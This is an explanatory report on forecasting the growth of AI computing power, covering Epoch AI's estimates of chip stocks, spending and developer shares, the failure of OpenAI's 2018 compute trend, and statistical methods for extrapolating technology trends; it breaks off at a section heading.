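# Forecasting the growth of computing: whether demand can sustain it, and how extrapolated trends have fared

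## What it means to say that computing keeps growing

Compute, or computing power, is the main physical input to modern artificial intelligence (AI). The word can mean a stock of working chips or the number of arithmetic operations computers perform in a task. Both have more than doubled annually in recent years, and AI forecasts often assume that they will keep doing so, since developers have generally got more capable models by using more compute. This assumption depends on engineers making better chips and on somebody paying for them.

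AI developers need compute for training and for inference. In training, computers build a model by working through a very large body of data and adjusting the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit. Inference is running the finished model for users, so every chatbot answer takes a little more compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, used roughly half of its compute in 2025 for inference and half for research and training. Epoch AI is a nonprofit research institute that estimates the world's AI chips, models and data centres, and much of the public discussion of compute relies on its numbers.

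Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single arithmetic step. The usual unit for a stock of chips is the H100-equivalent (H100e), named after Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. *AI Chip Sales*, a public database from Epoch AI, calculates a chip's H100e by dividing the peak number of 8-bit operations it can perform per second by the H100's number. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e. This measure uses only the chips' specifications. Memory, networking and software also affect how much work a chip does, so two fleets with the same H100e total can differ a good deal in useful output.

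A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal period. If it starts at N₀ and multiplies by g each year, it reaches N₀ × gᵗ after t years and doubles every (ln 2 ÷ ln g) years. The doubling time is about nine months at g = 2.5 and a little over five months at g = 5. Some forecasters prefer to express growth in orders of magnitude, or powers of ten, so 2.5 times a year becomes 0.40 orders of magnitude a year. Modest-looking differences in g compound quickly, and after five years a quantity has multiplied by about 98 at g = 2.5 but by 3,125 at g = 5.

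Analysts usually plot such series on a logarithmic chart, where each equal step up the vertical axis multiplies the quantity by the same factor, commonly ten. Steady exponential growth appears as a straight line, and a change in the growth rate appears as a bend. This makes a trend easy to read, but extending it is a little risky because equal steps on the chart can represent very different amounts. If the chart shows spending, the step from $1 billion to $10 billion is as tall as the step from $100 billion to $1 trillion, although the second is far harder to pay for.

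### Four series that are easy to confuse

"Compute is growing" can refer to at least four different measurements. All the rates below except OpenAI's come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard last updated in November. OpenAI's rate is derived from the estimates in the AI Chip Users explorer.

| Series | What it counts | Recent growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip price-performance | Computing performance per dollar of AI chips sold | 1.49× a year since 2023 | 1.7 years |
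| World supply of AI chips | Capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× a year since 2024 | 9 months |
| Compute of one developer | Capacity that OpenAI uses, mostly rented | about 4× a year, 2023–2025 | about 6 months |
| Largest training runs | FLOP spent on training frontier language models | 5× a year since 2020 | 5.2 months |

Price-performance is the closest of these to pure engineering, and it grows the slowest. A famous earlier trend related to it is Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip, at the size where each component cost least, had been doubling about every year. In 1975 he revised the pace to about every two years. Moore's law is an observation about what manufacturers had achieved at falling cost, and no physical principle guarantees the next doubling. It also concerns the number of components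 on a chip, which is related to the amount of computing a dollar buys but not the same.

For AI chips, Epoch AI measures performance per dollar directly and finds that it grew 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. It barely changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers turned to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Three years of data with one generational jump are a weak basis for a long forecast, and Epoch AI was using a historical rate of about 30% a year as recently as May 2026.

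The world stock of AI chips is much larger and growing faster. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip designers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, after the total tripled during that year. Because chips take time to install, about 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025 if the lag was one quarter, or about 12 million if it was two. The sales total also includes chips that owners have since retired, though with growth this fast the old chips are a small part of it. For most individual chips, the top of the estimate's uncertainty range is about twice the bottom.

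The total stock of computing capacity can grow at a different rate from annual sales. If the total tripled to 20 million H100e in 2025, suppliers sold about 13 million that year. Sales 2.5 times as large in 2026 would add about 33 million and bring the total to about 53 million, 2.7 times the 2025 figure. This illustrative calculation shows why the growth rate of the stock approaches that of sales. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the capacity sold each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly 6 times in 2023, when ChatGPT set off a rush for the H100. There are hints of a further slowdown since then, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before sales of Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, enter the figures.

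A single developer's computing capacity can grow faster than the world's if the developer takes a larger share of the chips. That share cannot pass 100%, so growth of this kind has a limit that growth in the world stock does not. OpenAI is a frontier developer, one of the companies that train the most capable models, and the only one to have disclosed several years of its capacity, which it gave as electrical power. It had 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts this to about 103,000, 386,000 and 1.7 million H100e, a seventeenfold rise in two years. At the end of 2025 OpenAI was still using only about 10% to 15% of the world's operating AI compute, and the five best-equipped frontier developers together probably used less than half. The rest served smaller developers, open models, recommendation systems and other work. More recent figures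 are for spending rather than capacity. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, compute spending is rising fourfold a year at Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, and threefold a year at OpenAI.

The compute of the largest training run is the number used most often in forecasts of AI capability. Epoch AI estimates that it grows fivefold a year, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6 times, and lists Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, as the largest known run at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Data on closed models have been sparse since early 2025, so the recent part of this series is less certain than the long straight line suggests. The size of the largest run is also only loosely tied to the other three measures. A developer with a million H100e could carry out dozens of runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of 2023, at the same time. It could make its largest run bigger without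 new chips, by training for longer or by taking machines away from experiments. It could also keep its largest run the same size while its fleet grows, if serving users is a better use of the hardware.

### Why the trend depends on buyers

A straight line on a logarithmic chart of the world's stock of computing is at best partly a fact about technology, because it also depends on demand. Epoch AI builds the series from chip sales, which it infers from revenue, prices and shipment volumes, so a chip that a factory could make but nobody orders adds nothing to it.

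The size of the buyers' contribution is visible in Epoch AI's data on price-performance, which also list spending. In the first quarter of 2023 buyers spent about $3.8 billion on the chips in that dataset. In the last quarter of 2025 they spent about $60 billion, in constant dollars, or sixteen times as much. Performance per dollar rose about two and a half times over the same period. Multiplied together, the two imply that the computing performance sold per quarter went up about fortyfold, and most of that came from larger budgets. (The starting figure is a little low, since coverage of some chipmakers begins only in 2024.)

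Even price-performance depends on purchases, because Epoch AI weights each chip by what buyers spent on it. The average dollar at the end of 2025 bought about 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second, while a dollar spent on Google's TPU v6e bought about 3.6 × 10¹². Part of that gap arises because the TPU figure uses Google's own procurement cost, which excludes the margin an outside customer would pay. But the average would still move if buyers changed what they ordered, even if what engineers could make stayed the same. Over a longer period, purchases also affect what engineers can make. Chip designers fund the next generation largely from sales of the current one, so a long slump in orders would probably slow the engineering.

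Supply also limits sales. The series measures how many chips customers wanted only when chips are plentiful, because in a shortage it measures how many the industry could deliver. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), updated in November, describes demand as still outstripping supply. Recent growth therefore probably understates how much buyers would have bought at the going price, and it is weak evidence of how much they would buy if supply were ten times as large.

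So a forecaster who extends the trend is claiming that future customers will find large-scale computing valuable enough to keep purchases growing. The sums involved make this a demanding claim. If the capacity sold each year keeps growing 2.5 times annually and price-performance keeps improving at 1.49 times, spending on chips must grow by a factor of about 1.7 each year, or about thirteenfold in five years. Buyers spent roughly $196 billion on the chips in Epoch AI's dataset in 2025. Thirteen times that is about $2.6 trillion a year by 2030, excluding servers, buildings and electricity.

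### The position at the end of 2026

Most of the money passes through hyperscalers, the few companies that own very large cloud data centres. By Epoch AI's count, five of them (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. They report their purchases as capital expenditure (capex), or spending on long-lived assets such as chips and buildings. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front capex for a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion.

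TrendForce, a market-research firm, estimated in October 2026 that nine cloud companies would spend $957 billion on capex in 2026, 106% more than in 2025, and over $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026). The nine are the five hyperscalers above and the Chinese companies ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. TrendForce has repeatedly raised its forecast for 2026. A year earlier, its *CSP CapEx to Soar Past US$520 Billion in 2026* (2025) forecast more than $520 billion for eight of these companies, leaving out ByteDance. By May 2026, the forecast was about $830 billion for all nine, according to TrendForce's *North American AI Data Center Expansion Drives 2026 CapEx of Top Nine* (2026).

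Company reports support the general picture. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the combined capex of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta at more than $210 billion for the third quarter of 2026, up 84% on a year earlier. The four companies planned to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion over the full year. The top of that range was $5 billion lower than in July, because Microsoft expected some capacity from outside suppliers to arrive late.

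Not all of this capex is for AI. Amazon's total includes warehouses and delivery equipment, and all of these companies still buy ordinary servers for their older businesses. TrendForce expects AI server revenue of about $479 billion in 2026, half the capex total. That is only a rough guide to AI's share of the capex, because other customers also buy AI servers and the revenue figure excludes the buildings and power equipment the servers need.

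A doubling of capex also does not mean a doubling of the computing it buys. TrendForce attributes part of the increase to more expensive components, especially memory, and to advance payments that secure supply. Evertiq's *Memory to account for 68% of cloud giant CapEx by 2027* (2026) reports a TrendForce estimate that memory will take 47% of the large cloud companies' capex in 2026 and 68% in 2027. Those shares look high, because 47% of $957 billion would be about $450 billion, nearly as much as TrendForce's figure for all AI server revenue. The rise in memory's share is more believable than the exact numbers, and it matters for a forecast because a higher price for the same memory raises capex without adding any compute. Epoch AI's price-performance series stops at the end of 2025, so it doesn't include the effect of the 2026 price rises.

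A forecaster has three outcomes to weigh. In a continuation, purchases rise fast enough for the world's stock of AI chips to keep growing at roughly its recent rate. In a slowdown, growth falls because the next uses of compute are not worth their price, or because buyers who want more chips run out of money. Epoch AI reported in June 2026 that hyperscalers' capital spending was on course to exceed their operating cash flow within months. The stock can still grow during a slowdown. If suppliers only matched their 2025 sales in 2026, it would rise from 20 million H100e to about 33 million. In a substitution, developers use better methods to get the same capability from less compute. That could reduce purchases, or it could make AI cheap enough that customers use far more of it and purchases rise.

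## Splitting a computing trend into spending, price and market share

A forecaster weighing continuation, slowdown and substitution first needs to know what the past growth consisted of. The capacity that buyers add in a year equals the money they spend on chips multiplied by the capacity each dollar buys. Growth factors multiply in the same way:

growth in new capacity = growth in spending × growth in price-performance

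For a single developer, the equivalent is:

growth in a developer's compute = growth in the world's stock × growth in the developer's share of it

Both equations hold by definition, provided that every term covers the same chips over the same period. They are useful because the factors have different limits. Price-performance may keep improving for a long time, though slowly. Spending depends on revenue and on investors' patience, and a market share cannot exceed 100%. Anyone who extends only the combined rate assumes that all of these factors will keep growing fast enough to sustain it.

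Spending and price-performance determine the yearly additions, while a developer's share is a share of the whole stock, so the forecaster has to convert one into the other. If the stock multiplied by G last year and additions multiply by a this year, then the stock multiplies this year by

1 + a × (1 − 1/G)

leaving out retired chips. After the tripling of 2025 (G = 3), level additions (a = 1) would still raise the world's stock by 67% in the first year, 40% in the second and 29% in the third. A trend break in orders therefore appears in sales well before it is obvious in the stock.

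### A worked example with a gap in it

In May 2026 Epoch AI noted that hyperscalers' capex was growing about 70% a year and that AI chips had historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year. Multiplying 1.7 by 1.3 gives growth of about 2.2 times a year in new capacity. Measured growth in 2025, when capex also rose about 70%, was 2.7 times. The two trends therefore leave a factor of about 1.2 unexplained, which would compound to about 2.7 over five years if it persisted.

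One possible explanation is that AI's share of capex rose. If chips accounted for 50% of capex in 2024, their share would have had to reach 61% in 2025 to explain the whole gap. Epoch AI reported in March 2026 that AI-related purchases drove Microsoft's latest $68 billion of additions to its physical assets, which is a sign of such a shift. At that pace, however, chips would account for all of capex within about three and a half years, and their share could rise no further. Purchases by other companies are a less likely explanation, since the hyperscalers' share of the world's AI compute rose over the period.

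Faster improvement in the chips probably explains more of the gap. In Epoch AI's table of quarterly chip sales, the entries for the first nine months add up to 3.4 million H100e of capacity in 2024 and 9.7 million in 2025, about 2.84 times as much. Spending on the chips rose from $73 billion to $135 billion, a factor of about 1.84, so each dollar bought about 1.54 times as much capacity. On these numbers, roughly two-thirds of the gap came from price-performance improving faster than its historical rate of 30%, and the rest from chip spending growing faster than capex.

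The table uses a single price for each type of chip, so all the improvement per dollar comes from buyers switching to better-value models. By Epoch AI's figures, a dollar spent on Nvidia's GB300 in the last quarter of 2025 bought 2.3 times as much computing as a dollar spent on the H100, and one spent on Amazon's Trainium2 bought 4.4 times as much. A switch of this size can happen only once per generation of chips. For the years ahead, a forecaster might reasonably assume that price-performance grows 1.3 to 1.5 times. If spending grows 1.7 times, new capacity would then grow 2.2 to 2.6 times.

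### The compute that OpenAI and Anthropic hold

Applying the share equation requires estimates for individual developers, which are rougher than the world total. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) bases its estimate for OpenAI on the electrical power the company disclosed. The method assumes that each year's added power went to the mix of chips Nvidia was selling at about that time, and divides that power by the amount each chip draws once installed. The result for the end of 2025 is 1.74 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million.

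A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending, $16.3 billion in 2025, gives nearly the same total, 1.64 million H100e. The estimates for a year earlier differ more, at 506,000 H100e based on spending and 384,000 based on power. OpenAI's compute therefore grew by a factor of 3.2 in 2025 by the spending method and 4.5 by the power method.

Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had 1.19 million H100e at the end of 2025, with an interval of 0.84 to 1.72 million. The estimate rests mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts, and OpenAI is not an ideal source because it is a rival. Reported spending was the only evidence Epoch AI had for the end of 2024. It divided annual spending of about $3.6 billion by a price of $1.95 per H100e-hour and by the 8,760 hours in a year, which gives 209,000 H100e.

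The two estimates imply that Anthropic's compute grew 5.7 times in 2025, but its reported spending on compute grew only 2.7 times between the two calendar years. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in 2025, and it uses many cheap Amazon and Google chips, which could explain the gap. The 5.7 figure is a weak basis for a trend because it compares an estimate derived from power with one derived from spending.

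The estimates also differ in which machines they include. Anthropic's total includes the machines that cloud companies use to run its models for their own customers, because Anthropic pays for them. OpenAI's total leaves out similar machines at Microsoft, which might increase it by up to a quarter.

### What happens when the share runs out

Together the two companies held about 2.9 million H100e at the end of 2025, which is 18% of the world's working AI compute if chips take one quarter to install and 24% if they take two. Epoch AI gives an illustration in which the pair starts at 20% and its compute quadruples each year while the world's triples. Their share would then grow by a third each year, passing 40% in two and a half years and reaching 84% in five. After about 5.6 years they would hold all of the world's AI compute, and from then on theirs could grow no faster than the total.

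The date depends heavily on how fast the world's stock grows. If it grows 2.5-fold a year, the recent rate for sales, the pair's share multiplies by 1.6 each year and reaches 100% in about three and a half years. Other buyers would also resist losing share well before then. Google DeepMind, Meta's AI lab and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) were together using about 3.2 million H100e at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's median estimates, and all five developers cannot grow faster than the total for long.

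Taking a larger share of the world's computing capacity also costs money, because much of it is already committed under long contracts. In spring 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100 equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. The deal moved existing chips from one developer to another. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are the most likely cause of a 30% rise in the price of renting AI chips in early 2026.

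Once a developer can no longer raise its share of the world's computing stock, its own computing can keep growing fourfold a year only if the world's stock does too. Annual additions to the stock would then also have to grow fourfold a year, and with price-performance improving 1.3 times a year, spending would have to grow about 3.1 times a year. At that rate, annual spending of $1 trillion would exceed $9 trillion two years later, which no plausible source of finance could supply unless AI had already transformed the economy. Recent growth at the leading developers is therefore a poor guide to their growth in the early 2030s, even if demand for their products stays strong.

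### The trend in "AI and Compute"

The best-known extrapolation of AI compute started from a trend driven mainly by spending. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) estimated the computation used to train well-known AI systems from 2012 onwards, and found that the amount used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months, or grown more than tenfold a year. It rose more than 300,000-fold between AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that made deep learning popular, and AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing program published by Google's DeepMind in October 2017.

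The analysis measured compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second sustained for a day, or about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations. Where a paper described a model in enough detail, the researchers counted the operations directly. Otherwise they multiplied the number of chips by their speed and the training time, usually assuming the chips achieved a third of their rated performance. They aimed to be right within a factor of two or three, which is adequate for a series that spans five orders of magnitude.

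OpenAI attributed the trend partly to better hardware, but mainly to researchers finding ways to use more chips in parallel and being willing to pay for them. It acknowledged that cost would eventually limit the trend. But the largest runs used hardware costing only single-digit millions of dollars, while the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware. Most AI chips were still used for inference, so companies could move some of them to training. OpenAI concluded that the trend could last several more years, and that it would be a mistake to be confident it would stop soon.

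Two months later Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, divided the trend into spending and price. He used a doubling time of 3.5 months, the figure OpenAI first published, according to AI Impacts. Computing was then becoming ten times cheaper every 4 to 12 years, far too slowly to sustain a tenfold increase each year without more spending. For the trend to continue, the cost of the largest run therefore had to rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Starting from about $10 million for AlphaGo Zero, it would reach $20 billion, roughly the research budget of Amazon or Google, in 3.5 to 4.5 years, and $200 billion, or 1% of US GDP, in 5 to 6 years.

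Much cheaper hardware might add another 3 or 4 years, so Carey put the outer limits at 3.5 and 10 years and stressed that the trend could stop sooner. One of his formulas inverts a growth rate. Correcting it gives a tenfold rise in cost every 1.05 to 1.3 years, which moves the limits a few months earlier but does not change the argument.

Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, repeated the exercise at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, using the prices Google charged to rent its chips. On the 2018 trend, the largest model at the end of 2021 would have needed about a million petaflop/s-days and cost over $450 million. By June 2026 the cost would have passed US GDP. Cheaper computing would delay that date by less than a year, to November 2026 if the compute a dollar buys doubled every four years, and to May 2027 if it doubled every two years.

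The trend was already failing. When OpenAI released the language model GPT-3 in 2020, the trend line put the largest training run at 20,000 petaflop/s-days, but GPT-3 had used only 3,640. Lohn and Musser recognised that this might be the start of the slowdown. They also expected AI progress to rely less on larger runs from then on, which was too pessimistic, because training compute kept growing quickly, though more slowly than before.

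Later estimates of that rate are less than half of OpenAI's. Epoch AI analyzed about three times as many models as it had previously and tentatively concluded that training compute was growing 4 to 5 times a year. It found similar growth among notable models, the ten largest models at any time, language models, and the top models of three leading developers. In another fit, covering models since 2010, it estimated growth of 4.4 times a year and attributed most of it to increased spending.

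The largest known run as of December 2026 is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. Our World in Data, using Epoch AI's database, estimates that it took about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations, nearly twice as many as Grok 4. The table compares this estimate with three extrapolations for the same month.

| Starting point and growth rate | Implied largest run (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
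| AlphaGo Zero in October 2017 (1,860 petaflop/s-days), doubling every 3.4 months | 4.7 × 10³² | about 500,000 |
| Lohn and Musser's line at GPT-3's release (20,000 petaflop/s-days), doubling every 3.4 months | 8 × 10³⁰ | about 9,000 |
| GPT-3's actual compute (3,640 petaflop/s-days), growing 4.4 times a year | 3.5 × 10²⁷ | about 4 |

Even the lower of the two figures based on the 2018 trend is physically impossible, because all 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, running at their rated peak, would have needed more than six years to complete a run of that size. The 4.4-fold rate comes much closer, but it is not a fair test of foresight because the fit includes models released after GPT-3.

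The two versions of the 2018 trend differ by a factor of more than 50 because AlphaGo Zero was an unusually large run. Lohn and Musser's line, extended back to October 2017, passes through about 35 petaflop/s-days, far below the 1,860 that AlphaGo Zero used. A forecast that starts from the latest record carries any such excess into every later year.

OpenAI's measurements were sound enough, but it was a mistake to extend a rate that depended on budgets growing 6 to 9 times a year from a very small base. Budgets can grow that fast while they are small compared with what a large company can afford, and applying the growth equation in 2018 would have shown that they would not stay that small.

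### Choosing the series, the start date and the unit

The right series to use depends on the question. OpenAI tracked single training runs because it thought they were the best guide to how powerful the best models would be. They are a poor guide to how many users AI companies can serve, which depends on the stock of chips. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs, so those runs can also grow by taking a larger share of the total. This growth too must stop, because a share cannot exceed 100%. The data are also incomplete, since about half of the notable models in Epoch AI's database have no compute figure, according to Our World in Data, and many of these are among the newest leading models.

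The start date can change the estimated growth rate as much as any economic assumption. Epoch AI's earlier fit to quarterly chip sales began in 2022 and gave growth of 3.3 times a year, while its October 2026 update starts in 2024 and gives 2.5 times. After five years, the first rate implies four times as much capacity sold per quarter as the second. The longer window includes the surge in demand that followed ChatGPT's release. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's revenue from AI computing hardware and related services rose from $11.3 billion to $38.9 billion in the fiscal year ending in January 2024.

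A change in coverage can also look like growth. The same series includes sales by AMD, Amazon and Huawei only from 2024. Epoch AI considers the effect on the trend minimal because these companies made up less than 10% of production at the time. But in its own table, they account for about a quarter of the capacity sold in the first quarter of 2024, so the 3.3 figure is probably somewhat too high.

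The unit also determines which improvements are counted. OpenAI's capacity grew faster in H100e than in gigawatts because newer chips do more work for the same power. The H100e counts only peak 8-bit operations, so it misses other improvements. Li finds in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times while 8-bit capacity grew 2.6 times.

Numerical precision also complicates price comparisons. Lohn and Musser noted that Nvidia's A100 chip of 2020 offered only 5% more full-precision operations per dollar than its 2017 predecessor. Yet Nvidia's newest processors could train models two to three times faster than those of 2017, largely by using less precise arithmetic. A forecaster who measures price-performance at full precision but capacity at 8-bit precision will find that capacity grew faster than price-performance can explain, and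 may wrongly attribute the difference to increased spending.

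## Fitting a trend and stating its likely error

Extending a series takes only a growth rate and a starting value. Estimating how far the forecast is likely to miss is harder. The best-tested method comes from research on technology costs. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) derived a formula for the error and checked it against thousands of simulated past forecasts.

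### A random walk with drift

The method uses the natural logarithm of a technology's unit cost, written y, because a constant percentage change in cost is then a constant step in y. Each year the logarithm moves by an average amount plus a random shock:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

The drift, μ, is the average yearly change, and it is negative for a technology that is getting cheaper. The shock, nₜ, comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation K, the volatility.

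The more familiar approach fits a straight line through all the points by regression. This treats each year's deviation as temporary, so the forecast returns to the line at once, however far away the latest observation is. In a random walk, shocks are permanent, so the forecast starts from the latest observation. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially over short periods.

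A forecaster needs only a short history of m yearly changes. The estimated drift is the average of those changes, which equals the last value of y minus the first, divided by m. The points in between have no effect on this estimate, so an unusual value in the first or last year can distort it. To estimate K², the forecaster adds up the squared differences between each change and the average, then divides by m − 1. The forecast for τ years ahead is the latest y plus τ times the drift. Converting this back from logarithms gives a median forecast, so the true cost is equally likely to fall above or below it.

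The formula for the error is:

expected squared error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term, τ, represents the shocks that will accumulate between now and the forecast date. The second, τ²/m, arises because the forecaster has to estimate the drift, and a small error in a growth rate compounds. If the drift is estimated from five yearly changes, the two terms are equal at a horizon of five years, but at twenty years the second is four times the first. The forecast error is in natural logarithms, so an error of 0.69 means the forecast is wrong by a factor of two.

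Because K is also an estimate, the errors follow Student's t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom, which makes large misses more likely than a normal distribution implies. The expected squared error grows by a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3), which doubles it when m is 5 and increases it by a quarter when m is 11.

### The test on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by hindcasting. They went to each year in a technology's past, fitted the model to the six years of data up to that point, and forecast costs up to 20 years ahead. The 53 technologies included transistors, solar panels, beer and many industrial chemicals, and yielded 6,391 forecasts. They divided each forecast error by the technology's estimated volatility so that errors could be compared across technologies.

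The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. This is probably because shocks are not independent, since a year of unusually fast improvement tends to be followed by another. Farmer and Lafond therefore let each year's shock include a fraction θ of the previous year's. With θ = 0.63, the predicted errors matched the real ones at nearly every horizon. For long horizons and long histories, this change multiplies the expected squared error by roughly (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²), or 1.9.

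That value of θ is partly a correction factor. θ averaged only about 0.25 when measured directly in the individual series, and errors simulated with that average were too small. The higher figure may also be compensating for other faults in the model, such as drifts that change over time.

The test also slightly favored the model. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13, including nuclear electricity and crude oil, because their costs had not fallen significantly over the whole record. A forecaster at the time could not have known which technologies would fail to improve. Even among the remaining 53, costs tended to fall more slowly than forecast at horizons beyond 11 years. Still, such a simple model predicted its own errors impressively well, and longer histories improved it further, at least up to 16 years.

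The solar panel data covered 33 yearly changes, with costs falling about 10% a year and a volatility (K) of 0.15. The model gave a probability of about 5% that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. Across the technologies studied, those that improved faster were also more volatile. That relationship can be used to estimate K roughly when a series is too short to measure it directly.

### Wright's law and the role of demand

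The random-walk model makes progress depend on the calendar alone. (The researchers call this Moore's law, extending the name from transistor counts to any cost that falls exponentially.) Theodore Wright proposed a different relationship in 1936 after studying aircraft production. Under Wright's law, unit cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production, the total number of units ever made, doubles:

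cost = a × (cumulative production)^ω

The constant a sets the scale, and the exponent ω is negative. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) estimated ω at −0.38 for solar panels, so each doubling of cumulative production reduced the price by about 23%.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared six such laws on 62 technologies. Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. A rule based only on current annual production did worse at short horizons, which suggests that accumulated experience matters as well as economies of scale. The researchers discarded a model that combined Wright's and Moore's laws because it forecast badly, although it fitted the past well. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026) reports a similar result for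 predicting when technologies will advance. Adding twenty product indicators to a model that used only past advances made it less accurate in most years.

Wright's and Moore's laws perform so similarly because production usually grows exponentially. If cumulative production grows at a steady rate r, a cost that depends on production changes at the steady rate ω × r, as it would if it depended on time. In the solar data, r was 0.318 a year in logarithms. Multiplying by ω, which was −0.38, gives −0.121, the same as the drift measured directly from prices. Fluctuations in production rarely make the two forecasts differ much, because one year's output is a small part of the cumulative total, which still grows smoothly. Lafond and colleagues tested both laws on 51 technologies and found that the laws' forecasts usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts.

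Wright's law and Moore's law give different forecasts when demand departs from its trend. If cumulative solar production had grown half as fast, Wright's law would have implied that prices fell by about 6% a year, while Moore's law would still have implied about 11%. A forecast that demand for computing will fall while price-performance keeps improving as fast as before therefore needs a reason why lower demand would not slow that improvement.

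The evidence that production causes costs to fall is weaker than the evidence that the two are correlated. Cheaper products attract more buyers, so falling costs must also increase production, and Lafond and colleagues say that the causal relationship is not established. Their tests of Wright's law used the actual figures for future production. A forecaster has to predict demand first, and the errors in that prediction may outweigh the accuracy gained by using Wright's law.

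### Letting the growth rate fade

Both methods assume that the recent growth rate will last. A damped trend assumes that it will fade, and it has one of the best records in forecasting. Its forecast for h periods ahead is:

current level + (φ + φ² + … + φʰ) × current trend

The damping factor φ lies between 0 and 1. At φ = 1 the trend continues unchanged, and at φ = 0 the forecast is the current level. For a series growing 70% a year, applying the formula to the logarithm with φ = 0.8 a year gives growth of 53% in the first year, 40% in the second and 31% in the third. The series would eventually level off at about 8.4 times its present size.

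*Forecasting Trends in Time Series* (Gardner and McKenzie, 1985) tested damping on 1,001 series from a forecasting competition, in which researchers compare methods on data withheld from the fitting. Damping beat methods that extend a straight line, particularly at long horizons. *Why the damped trend works* (Gardner and McKenzie, 2009) fitted the method to 3,003 series from a later competition, and the best-fitting version included some damping in 70% or 84% of them, depending on how the starting values were set. The accuracy results are better evidence for damping than these percentages, which slightly overstate the case. The fitting procedure could not choose a φ above 1, so where a trend was constant, any error in φ could only look like damping.

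Gardner and McKenzie also interpret φ as the probability that the current trend survives each period. A damped forecast is then an average over futures in which growth continues and futures in which it has stopped. The probability of a trend break in computing is left to the final forecast, but anyone who extends a trend without damping implicitly sets that probability at zero.

The advantage over cruder methods is modest. *The M4 Competition*, a study of a larger contest, found that 12 of the 17 most accurate methods were combinations of several forecasts. One simple combination averages a damped-trend forecast with forecasts from two other smoothing methods. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) found that, on 1,000 monthly series from that contest, this combination was 9% more accurate than repeating the last value with a seasonal adjustment. The forecasts extended only 18 months ahead and most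 of the series were ordinary business and economic data, so these results are weak evidence of how much to damp a trend during an investment boom.

### Asking what is pushing the series

A statistical method sees only the numbers, while a forecaster usually knows something about why they moved. Armstrong and Collopy (1993), in *Causal Forces*, proposed a simple way to use that knowledge. Before extending a series, the forecaster decides which kind of force acts on it:

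| Force | Effect on the series | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Growth | Pushes it up, whatever the recent trend | Sales of a product under active promotion |
| Decay | Pushes it down, whatever the recent trend | Production costs |
| Supporting | Reinforces the recent trend in either direction | Possibly property prices |
| Opposing | Resists the recent trend in either direction | Stocks of goods in a warehouse |
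| Regressing | Pulls it towards a normal value | The share of births that are male |

Their rule is not to extend a trend that runs against the force. In 20 economic and demographic series where the two conflicted, they compared a standard trend method with a forecast of no change. Six years ahead, the median error was 19.9% for the trend method and 11.9% for the no-change forecast. In four other sets of data, covering product sales, naval personnel, Chinese epidemics and economic statistics, ignoring the contrary trend cut long-range errors by about 43%. Specifying a force helped only when it was clear. In 25 series where the researchers disagreed or felt unsure about the force, specifying one made the forecasts slightly worse, though not significantly.

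At least two forces act on AI capex. Rising use of AI pushes it up, and the limits of companies' cash and credit restrain further increases. Armstrong and Collopy allowed only one force per series, but they suggested splitting a series so that each part has its own. Armstrong (2005), in *Decomposition by Causal Forces*, reports that splitting cut the error by more than half in nine series that fully or partly met the conditions for it. This is another reason to separate spending from price-performance before projecting either, since engineering progress pushes price-performance up and nothing comparable to a credit limit opposes it.

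### Three curves through the same points

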